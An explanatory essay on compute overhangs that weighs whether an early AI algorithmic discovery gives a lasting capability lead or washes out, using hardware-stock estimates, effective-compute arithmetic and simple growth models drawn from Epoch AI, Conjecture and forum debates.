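# Compute overhang and whether early AI discoveries give a lasting lead

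## What is a compute overhang, and why might it keep a head start from washing out?

Progress in artificial intelligence depends mainly on better methods and more compute, meaning the amount of calculation available for training or running AI systems. Someone can think of a better method at any time, but compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, which companies must plan, finance and build well in advance. A compute overhang is the gap between what installed compute (hardware already built and powered) does with present methods and what it could do with better ones. People discuss overhangs when debating how suddenly AI might improve, and whether an early discovery changes the course of the technology or only the order in which discoveries are made.

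Suppose that in January a researcher at an AI company finds a training method that gets the same result with a third of the compute, and that someone else would otherwise have found it in July. She has a six-month head start. Her discovery doesn't speed up chip deliveries, because the factories are already full. The head start washes out if, after July, AI capabilities are the same as they would have been if the method had been found in July.

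### The wash-out argument

The argument that head starts wash out runs roughly like this:

1. What AI can do at a given date depends on the methods known by then and the compute available by then.
2. Compute is the scarce input, and it arrives on a schedule that no single idea changes.
3. Ideas need compute too, both for the experiments that test them and for the large training runs in which they pay off. An idea that comes before its hardware therefore has to wait.
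4. Other researchers have similar machines and similar problems, and would have found the idea within months.
5. By July, then, the two histories have the same chips and the same methods. Only the order of discoveries differs.

That ideas need experiments is hardly in dispute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) starts from the observation that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate new algorithms, so that restricting compute may slow the algorithms as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the thought into a model. They borrow from economics an equation for the production of ideas:

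dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI methods, X is the compute that goes into experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. λ governs how much additional experiments help, while β makes ideas harder to find as they accumulate, so the higher A is, the smaller its percentage growth for a given amount of experiment. If X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. A lucky discovery gives a head start by lifting A above the path that experimental compute sets for it, but later discoveries then come more slowly and A drifts back towards that path. Because compute has been growing so fast, Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of convergence "on the order of months".

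Whitfill and colleagues offer the best formal support for the wash-out argument, but their result follows largely from their assumptions. Their main model assumes that research labour, human or artificial, is never the constraint. They acknowledge that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware. Their data test how compute turns into capability, but not whether compute determines how quickly new ideas are found. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, they found that the length of the tasks a model can complete rises roughly as a power of its training compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level.

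The claim that somebody else would soon have found the idea is more contentious. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists it among "dangerous arguments". Its example is the researcher Paul Christiano's defence of work on training language models from human feedback. Christiano argued that the more important the technique became, the more certain it was that people would have developed it anyway. Conjecture objects that markets only approach efficiency under heavy competition. This objection has some force for an unusual idea that few people are pursuing, but less for one that several rival laboratories need soon.

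### The overhang reply

The reply leaves the delivery schedule alone and looks at the machines that have already arrived.

1. Installed compute is large, and present methods get much less out of it than better methods would.
2. A new method is software, so a company can apply it to chips it already owns.
3. Capabilities therefore jump as soon as the company has retrained its models or changed the programs that run them. In the example this happens well before July.
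4. For the months in between, the company has abilities it would otherwise lack, and it can use them to do research, earn money or attract investment.
5. What it does with them may change what happens after July, so the head start need not wash out.

The two arguments differ on whether an idea can be used before new hardware is available. They can otherwise share nearly every assumption, including when a rival would have found the same method.

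There is decent evidence that at least some ideas can be used right away, without new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training algorithm in their next pre-training runs (the long first stage, in which a model learns from masses of text), and that a more efficient way of running a finished model lowers costs immediately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues, against sceptics who expect chip production to hold AI back, that better architectures, training methods and data could raise capabilities a great deal on existing hardware.

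One real example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from a Chinese company that had limited access to the best chips because of export controls. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours. The final run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, on more powerful chips. Epoch AI credits the difference to several improvements in method, including an architecture that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. An elevenfold saving is large for software, but it leaves out the experiments that led up to the final run, and under the wash-out argument, those experiments are where compute is needed.

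### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

E = A × C

C is physical compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, where A = 1 for January's ordinary methods. In this example, the company owns 100 units of compute in January and receives 10 more each month. The new method triples efficiency, so A = 3.

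| Month | Installed compute (C) | E if the idea comes in January | E if the idea comes in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| April | 130 | 390 | 130 |
| July | 160 | 480 | 480 |

The idea raises effective compute from 100 to 300 without any new chips, though the company must first finish a training run. Chip deliveries alone would have taken twenty months to do the same. The bottom row supports the wash-out argument, because the two histories are level by July. But they are level only on the assumption that the early finder discovers nothing else between January and July, which an advocate of the overhang reply would not accept.

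Nobody observes A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that analysts usually infer it from the rise in capabilities that growth in training compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity from the growth that labour and capital don't explain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute for image recognition roughly every nine months. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly reflecting how hard this progress is to measure.

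The compute-equivalent gain is a more exact measure for a single method. It is the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate it. Researchers measure the performance of two models trained with the same compute, C, one with the new technique and one without. They then estimate C′, the compute the old approach would have needed to match the score of the model with the technique, and divide C′ by C. If the old approach would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

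One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had about twenty times its training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that learning to use the tools was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The additional training used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. This is the kind of gain the overhang reply relies on, but it is narrow, because the tools helped with particular tasks such as arithmetic, whereas twenty times the training compute would have improved the model at nearly everything.

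The formula E = A × C has another problem, which supports the other side. It treats A as the same for small and large machines, but many methods are scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. If that is right, much of what looked like steady progress from many new ideas came from two ideas whose gains grew with compute.

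*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case of this, in which better algorithms raise capabilities proportionally only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 20 to 60 triples capabilities. Raising it from 60 to 300 helps only up to 100, and the rest of the improvement has no effect until more chips arrive. For a method like this, the wash-out argument is right that the full benefit has to wait for more compute. The size of an overhang therefore depends on the particular idea as well as the hardware.

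### Where the phrase comes from, and what else it means

The idea of a compute overhang predates the term. In the 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge expected the software for machine intelligence to come slowly and after many false starts, by which time hardware would be "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". The earliest traceable use of "hardware overhang" is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff*, from December 2008. Yudkowsky compared processors running at two billion steps a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. Since nobody knew how to use such machines for thinking, he argued, getting AI right "could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". He used the phrase "hardware overhang" without explaining it, so the term may well be older.

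Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the expectation that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), describes two possible worlds. In the first, hardware limits AI, so the first human-level system needs about the largest machine its makers can afford. No spare machines are left for copies, and further growth can go only as fast as hardware improves. In the second, software limits AI while chips keep improving, so there is immediately enough hardware to run many copies of the first system, or faster ones. On this account, an overhang exists only when hardware is not the limit. The overhang reply has to make the stronger claim that hardware can be scarce and badly used at the same time, which is plausible because a shortage of hardware does not ensure that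 it is used efficiently.

The term also referred to room for many copies in the debate around Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses it the same way, defining it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody has written the software. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a study of chess programs that a writer called hippke published in August 2020, shifts the meaning towards methods and defines an overhang as a situation where enough compute is available but the algorithms are suboptimal.

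In *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman reported that different friends defined the term differently. Stein-Perlman thought the best candidate for a standard definition was how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts uses the term this way in *Cruxes for overhang* to ask what would happen if a government capped training runs and then suddenly lifted the cap.

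A company that has 100,000 chips but has used at most 10,000 of them in a training run could have an overhang in any of these senses. It has one in Bostrom's sense if its finished system needs so few chips that the company can run thousands of copies. It has one in Stein-Perlman's sense because it could train on ten times as many chips next month without any new idea. It has one in hippke's sense if a better method would get more out of the same 10,000 chips. Only an overhang in hippke's sense directly counters the wash-out argument, because the gain comes from the idea itself, as a rise in A. From here on, "compute overhang" is used only in hippke's sense.

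### An immediate jump may still be temporary

Even if the researcher's method works on existing chips and capabilities jump in January, capabilities a year later could be the same as they would have been without the jump. The LessWrong version of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which everyone knows for certain that advanced AI is exactly X years away. Pressing a button makes X/2 years of research happen instantly, after which research stops for X/2 years. The jump is enormous and immediate, but advanced AI still arrives on the same date.

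A real jump would end like that only if its later effects were "fully screened off", meaning that nobody invested more because of impressive demonstrations and longer experience with the better systems yielded no additional insights. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raised a related doubt, writing that overhangs are "one-off events" and that developers had probably used up the obvious ones already.

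A jump in capabilities is absorbed when they return to the level or path people expected without it. How soon a jump comes depends on the installed hardware and how much of it the new method can use. Whether it is absorbed depends on what people do and what else they discover during the months they gain.

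## How much installed hardware can a new idea use, and how soon?

### The stock of AI hardware

AI chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI hardware. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents if it can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, which matters a good deal for running models.

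The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Growth may have slowed, as Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the 4.6-fold rise in inference capacity with a 2.6-fold rise in raw compute. If raw compute keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the world will have roughly 41 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

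Tripling efficiency would be a big jump for one idea, but it would add only about as much as eleven months of hardware growth at the faster rate, or fourteen months at the slower one.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips.

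The companies that build the leading models use much less than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about a million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running at the time, if chips take about three months to install. Companies used the rest to serve cloud customers, choose advertisements, rank social media posts and run smaller models. If OpenAI had kept an idea to itself, it could therefore have used that idea on about a ninth of the world's working AI hardware.

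Even a single company splits its hardware among several uses. Epoch AI infers from reported figures that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half for serving customers. In 2024 the research share was higher, but most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a company can use only part of its research compute to train a new model from scratch, unless it stops doing other things.

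### Four routes from idea to capability

The quickest ideas to apply change only the prompt or the software that runs a finished model. In May 2022, researchers from the University of Tokyo and Google reported that a version of GPT-3 solved far more arithmetic problems when the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step". Anyone with access to the model could try this the same day. A change to the software takes longer, perhaps days or weeks, because the company has to test it before customers use it. Either kind of change can reach every machine that serves the model, which in OpenAI's case means about half the fleet.

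Further training of an existing model usually takes weeks or a few months. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, the same base model after reasoning training, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning training rewards a language model for reaching checkable answers through long written reasoning. The 25-day gap somewhat understates the time needed, since DeepSeek had begun the research earlier. Further training needs only a small part of a company's hardware, but the company can copy the resulting model file to all the machines that were running the old version. The improvement can therefore be used on about as much hardware as a better prompt can.

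Training a model from scratch takes longer. DeepSeek-V3's final run took about eight weeks on 2,048 chips, and larger models take longer or need more machines. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Repeating it on a tenth of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet would have taken twelve weeks, assuming each H100-equivalent delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Small experiments have to come first and safety tests afterwards, so the researcher with the January discovery can hardly have a finished model before April or May. Preparation therefore takes up more than half of her six-month head start.

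Ideas that need different chips take the longest to put to use. Arithmetic with less precise numbers, for example, gives its full benefit only on chips with circuits for it. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do 8-bit arithmetic at full speed but has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Nvidia added in the Blackwell generation in 2024. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. A 4-bit method could therefore run at full speed on about that share less than two years after suitable chips appeared. On other chips it would still save memory.

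A method for which nobody has yet designed a chip would have to wait years for the first suitable ones. Until then, no suitable hardware would be installed, so the overhang reply would not apply. Once the chips were on sale, they could spread quickly. Installation at the cloud company CoreWeave used to take about three months but had come down to weeks by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. When the stock of chips grows 3.3 times a year, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of it.

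Most AI software ideas don't face this problem. Graphics-style chips do fairly general parallel arithmetic, and they stay useful for years. Epoch AI found that the median time between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

### How many copies could the training hardware run?

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same machines can run a great many copies. This is the older sense of "overhang", and it affects how much a company can do with a new model on its first day.

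A little algebra gives the size of the effect. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model), while running takes about two. Hardware that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds could therefore write about 3D tokens in another T seconds, provided it ran equally efficiently. If one copy writes s tokens a second, then

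copies ≈ 3D / (s × T)

The number of copies of a model that its training hardware can run depends on the amount of training text, the speed of each copy and the length of the training run. The model's size doesn't matter, because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If such a run lasted thirty days, and each copy wrote 40 tokens a second, the hardware could run about 430,000 copies. A company that used more chips to finish sooner could run more.

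In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, devrandom (2024) used a different method and reached a higher figure. One H100 running the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 generates about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each. Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, which could run 1.2 million copies. devrandom assumed that the same ratios would hold for a model with human-level general abilities.

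That estimate is now more than two years old, and Epoch AI has since published the numbers needed to test it. Its analysts used a performance model, fitted to measurements from real machines, to calculate how fast 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could generate text if they all ran Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model in May 2026 by Epoch AI's index. The result depends heavily on how much text Kimi has to process before it starts generating. Each chip has about two and a half times the H100's rated speed, so together they equal roughly 8.5 million H100s. Dividing the total output by 8.5 million gives the output per H100-equivalent, which can be used to calculate how many copies clusters of different sizes could run, again at 40 tokens a second.

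| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all 3.4 million chips | Per H100-equivalent | Copies on 24,000 H100-equivalents | Copies on 300,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2,400 | 1.4 million | 18 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 700 | 420,000 | 5.3 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 | 35,000 | 440,000 |

The last column matches the size of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis. For short requests, devrandom's figure of 2,000 tokens per chip has proved surprisingly accurate. For long ones, such as those from a programming agent that keeps a whole project in view, it is about 30 times too high. The true figure for agents is probably somewhere in between, because Epoch AI treated each request as new, whereas an agent working on the same project all day can keep much of what it has already read.

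The best closed models are also larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same hardware can run fewer copies of them. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that memory supplies for 2025 to 2027 would allow enough hardware to run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model, but only tens to hundreds of millions of copies of the most capable models. If a cluster like Colossus 1 can run a tenth as many copies of a leading model as of Kimi K2.6, it could run between 40,000 and two million. Devrandom's figure of a million is within that range, but it depends on a much larger cluster than Meta's.

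The range is so wide because of memory. A commenter under devrandom's essay pointed out that copies of a model can share its parameters, but each copy needs its own working memory to store what it has read so far. In the commenter's example, a model with 100 trillion parameters needs working memory equal to 1% of its size for each copy, so a million copies take about ten million chips. That is pessimistic by current standards. The example implies something like 1,000 gigabytes per copy, while Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, and so about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. But even at 4.5 gigabytes per copy, 24,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each could hold no more than about 430,000 copies, however fast the chips calculated.

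Devrandom expected a million copies to amount to a "collective superintelligence", partly because identical copies can all adopt an improvement as soon as one has it. Other commenters replied that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 working together had not proved as clever as a much better model, and that identical copies share the same blind spots. Copies certainly add labour, which would help a company a lot if it had many research tasks to do at once, but might help very little if it were stuck on a single hard problem.

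### Busy machines

However, a company whose hardware is in full use has to stop doing something else before it can use that hardware for a new idea. AI hardware is already heavily used. In 2026 Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year, while rough measures of demand grow about tenfold.

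How much this matters depends on the idea. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, of which 50 serve customers, 40 run experiments and 10 train the next model. Three discoveries would affect it quite differently:

- A program that halves the compute needed for each answer frees 25 units at once, and no customer notices.
- A training method that triples efficiency lets the 10 training units do the work of 30. It displaces nothing, because the company was going to train a model anyway, though it may have to wait for the current run to finish or abandon it.
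- A method that gives better answers by using five times as much compute for each one would need 250 units to serve the same customers. The company doesn't have them, so it must ration the method, charge more for it or take machines away from research.

The objection is much stronger against the last kind of idea than against the other two. An efficiency gain frees the hardware capacity it needs. Long written reasoning is the last kind of idea when a model is running, which is one reason companies make it optional or charge for the extra text.

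New ideas can get more output from fully booked machines because a chip can be busy all day while much of its circuitry waits. Arithmetic speed limits how fast a language model reads a prompt. When the model writes an answer, the chips spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory, and the arithmetic units stand idle. Chunked prefill uses that idle capacity to read the next batch of prompts while the model writes the current answers. Based on Epoch AI's theoretical timings for a rack of 72 chips with 869 short requests, this cuts the time for a batch from about 2.2 seconds to 1.3. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

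Most large providers probably use speculative decoding already, so the spare capacity it exploits is no longer available, but some other capacity is still unused. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real tests, the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, though the memory figure also includes the effect of communication delays between chips.

The reply fails when a method saves a resource that wasn't scarce. If memory traffic limits speed, halving a program's arithmetic will barely make it faster. Hardware makers have been working on this bottleneck, so counting arithmetic alone gives a misleading picture of the installed stock. By Li's index, which also counts memory and the links between chips, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Much of the older hardware is therefore less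 useful for long agent tasks than its H100-equivalents imply.

Networks also limit how much installed hardware a new idea can use. A thousand chips freed in each of fifty data centres can serve customers, but they can't easily train one large model together, because chips must constantly exchange results during training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. It also projects that power shortages will push companies towards training across several sites. If companies get good at that, they will be able to use more of the scattered chips in a single training run.

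Some chips are unsuited to a new method, as the H100 is to one that uses 4-bit arithmetic, and others aren't running. *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2025 that he had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Microsoft lacked buildings with power for them, and no method, however efficient, can use chips until they have power.

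### Cheaper access and higher performance

A company can take an efficiency gain in two ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call them the access effect and the performance effect. In their model the performance of an AI system depends on the money invested in training it:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment, f_h turns money into compute, and f_a turns compute into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given investment buys (the performance effect). If a new method triples efficiency, a company with 100 units of compute can train its old model with about 33, or use all 100 to train a model that would previously have taken 300.

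The access effect has been large. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. Models have also become cheaper to use. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o cost between a sixth and a quarter as much to use at launch as GPT-4 did when it launched. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched the performance that OpenAI's GPT-5 had achieved in August 2025. GPT-5.5, the stronger model OpenAI released in April 2026, was priced 7.5 times as high as Kimi K2.6.

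That comparison shows both effects. Users of the cheap model got last year's abilities for less, while those who paid more got abilities that no model had offered before. Pilz and colleagues argue that this is what usually happens when everyone has the same methods. Smaller developers gain abilities that only the leaders used to have, but meanwhile the leaders' larger investments take them further ahead. The pattern does not hold where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so another improvement in method would give the leader almost nothing and let everyone else catch up.

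The performance effect matters more than the access effect in the dispute about head starts, because the overhang reply depends on new abilities. It is also slower, at least for training methods, since a company must train a new model to get it. A better serving program can produce the access effect within days, but it gives the company more of an ability it already has. The company can turn this access effect into a performance effect by using the freed machines for longer reasoning or a larger training run. The size of the resulting gain is hard to predict. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, such as solving programming problems. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability may appear abruptly, so the same efficiency gain could change what a model can do much more in one year than in another.

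## When would a jump last, and when would it fade?

Suppose the researcher's idea runs on machines her company already owns, so capabilities jump in January. Whether any of the jump remains two years later depends on what other people would have done without her. A small model lets us change one assumption at a time.

### The simplest model

If effective compute grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Let y be that logarithm, and let r be the amount it rises each year from new chips and all other ideas. The researcher's idea adds L, the logarithm of its compute-equivalent gain. Someone else would have found it at date T, but she finds it at T − d, where d is her head start. For now, r stays the same whatever she does.

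Without the head start: y = rt before T, and y = rt + L from T onwards.

With the head start: y = rt before T − d, and y = rt + L from T − d onwards.

On a graph, these are two parallel sloping lines, one L above the other. Both histories start on the lower line and end on the upper one, and they differ only in when they step up. The head start's entire effect lies in a parallelogram between the lines, L high and d wide.

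To find out how much sooner AI reaches a given level, compare the dates at which the two histories get there. Take a level above rT + L, which is where the slower history stands just after it gets the idea. Both histories are on the upper line by then, so both arrive at (y − L)/r, and the head start has saved no time. Now take the level rT, which the slower history reaches just as the idea comes in. The faster history gets there in the jump itself, at T − d, or, if the jump falls short, by ordinary growth along the upper line, at T − L/r. So

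largest advance = min(d, L/r)

No other level gains more time, because the upper line is only L/r ahead of the lower one, and after a delay of d the slower history has everything the faster one had. Here L/r is the time ordinary growth would need to add as much as the idea adds.

In this worked example, effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the result of hardware growing 3.3 times and methods improving threefold. The idea triples efficiency, and the head start is six months. In base-10 logarithms, r is 1 a year, L is 0.477 and d is half a year. L/r is 0.477 years, or about 5.7 months, slightly less than the head start. The table counts months from the beginning of January, when effective compute is 100 units.

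| Effective compute | Month reached, idea in January | Month reached, idea in July | Advance in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 300 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 700 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 950 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |

If the idea is found in January, effective compute jumps from 100 to 300 and then grows to about 950 by July. If it is found in July instead, ordinary growth has already raised effective compute to 316, and the idea triples that to the same 950. Finding the idea six months earlier therefore means reaching the levels between 100 and 950 an average of only 2.9 months earlier, with the average taken on a logarithmic scale.

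So a head start matters a lot for an ability that needs 300 units and not at all for one that needs 2,000. Small ideas matter little even if somebody finds them very early. A 20% improvement can't bring any level of ability forward by more than a month when effective compute otherwise grows tenfold a year. An idea of a given size can bring a level forward by more when growth is slower. If effective compute grew only 3.3 times a year, L/r would exceed the six-month head start, and the largest advance would be the full six months.

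Conjecture warned in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that if every safety researcher dismissed a small acceleration, the accelerations would quickly add up. They do, up to a point. If one person brings forward a 20% improvement from July to January, AI reaches any given level of capability less than a month early. If ten people each do this, they multiply effective compute by 6.2, and AI reaches some levels as much as six months early. Levels beyond the one AI would have reached in July still arrive no earlier.

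### What immediacy changes

The model so far assumes that an idea works on the day somebody finds it. Suppose that using the idea first requires a four-month training run. Someone who finds it in January then has nothing to show until May, but someone who finds it in July would also have to wait, until November. Both dates slip equally, so the whole parallelogram moves four months to the right and keeps its shape.

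Waiting for hardware is different because the chips arrive on a fixed date no matter who has the idea. If the idea needs chips that arrive in April, her six-month lead shrinks to three months. If they arrive in August, both histories step up in August and the head start changes nothing, which is the purest case of the wash-out argument. Installed hardware that can already run the idea therefore preserves the full six-month lead, the width of the parallelogram, but doesn't affect what happens afterward.

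A disagreement about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out its intermediate steps, depends on this difference. According to Conjecture, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that runs on language models, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and the delay "drastically slowed down progress". A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* doubted that the idea came from there. The commenter thought it caught on at about the time models became capable enough to use it, around when Google's large model PaLM appeared, and that delays had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive.

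If the commenter was right, the players found the idea early, but it was of very little use until bigger models arrived, so most of their apparent head start never existed. Conjecture replied that several sources had told it the AI Dungeon story. That supports the claim about who knew first, but it doesn't show how much the technique would have improved the models of the time, which the argument depends on.

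### If nobody else would have found the idea

If T goes to infinity, the world never gets the idea without the researcher. The history with her steps up to the upper line in January, while the other stays on the lower line permanently. With her, every later level arrives L/r sooner, or 5.7 months in the example. This lead lasts but doesn't grow, so ten years later effective compute is still three times what it would have been, and AI is still 5.7 months ahead.

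Conjecture thought such a lead would grow. A graph in its February 2023 essay shows two exponential curves of AI capabilities, one of which gets a small lift early on. The lifted curve reaches the level of the first "lethal" AI far sooner. Conjecture concluded that a slight early increase in capabilities could bring catastrophe significantly closer.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, objected in the comments that the lift in the graph wasn't small. It brought the catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the time remaining, so it had to be worth as much as everyone else's work over that time. He suggested that an effect this large might take something like a new training method that got GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's compute. Another commenter noticed that one curve was about twice as high as the other at the crucial point. If both had the same doubling time,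 the "small" increase was a full doubling at once.

Leo Gao of OpenAI then separated two claims that the graph runs together. One is that a small improvement now makes a bigger difference to capabilities later. Gao thought this obviously true. The other is that it shortens the time to some threshold by more than the improvement was worth at the start, and this is false for an exponential. If progress follows dC/dt = kC, multiplying capabilities by m gives

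m × C₀e^(kt) = C₀e^(k(t + ln m / k))

The right-hand side is the old curve, moved earlier by ln m / k. That amount doesn't depend on when the improvement comes or how far away the threshold is, so a doubling always brings the threshold one doubling time closer. Shah agreed and said that only the claim about time mattered. He wrote that you can find how much an advance shortens the wait just by estimating how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

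The essay's reply was that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. The example given was a discovery that brings an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year. After ten years the $2 billion has become $12.4 billion. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, it reaches $619 billion without the discovery, and the extra $12.4 billion is still 2% of that. Investment with the discovery runs about 40 days ahead of investment without it in both the first year and the tenth.

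Shah and Gao were right about the mathematics, but the graph has a more basic problem as a reply to the wash-out argument. Conjecture introduced it with the words "even if" the technique would have come eventually, yet the two curves never meet. In the simplest model, they would meet on the day somebody else found the technique, and would stay apart forever only if nobody else ever did. Shah's estimate has the same limitation, because it gives the most time an advance can save and leaves out the possibility that the field would soon have made the same advance.

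It is hard to be sure that nobody else would ever find an idea. If the chance that nobody would is one in ten, the expected permanent lead in the example is about 17 days. Conjecture's point about inefficient markets is best understood as an argument for a higher estimate of that chance.

Gao allowed that the claim about time might hold if progress were hyperbolic, meaning that growth speeds up as capabilities rise. The arithmetic supports this. If dC/dt = kC², C reaches infinity at a finite date, R years from January. Tripling C in January cuts the wait to R/3. Tripling it in July, after half a year has passed, cuts the remaining wait to a third of R − ½, for a total of R/3 + ⅓. The head start therefore brings the date forward by four months, even though others find the same idea in July. No real quantity goes to infinity, so this pattern can hold only for a limited time, and it requires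 capabilities to feed back into progress, for instance through revenue or automated research.

### If rivals move on to the next idea

In the simplest model, the people who would have found the idea in July carry on as if nothing had happened. That is odd if someone else publishes it in January, because anyone who was looking for the same thing can look for something else instead.

Suppose chips and ideas contribute equally to progress, each multiplying effective compute by about 3.2 a year. Suppose also that the whole field couldn't start on its next problem until it solved this one. Publication in January then makes every later idea arrive six months sooner. Chips still arrive on their original schedule, and ideas account for only half of progress, so AI reaches later levels three months sooner. That lead lasts as long as ideas keep coming at the same pace.

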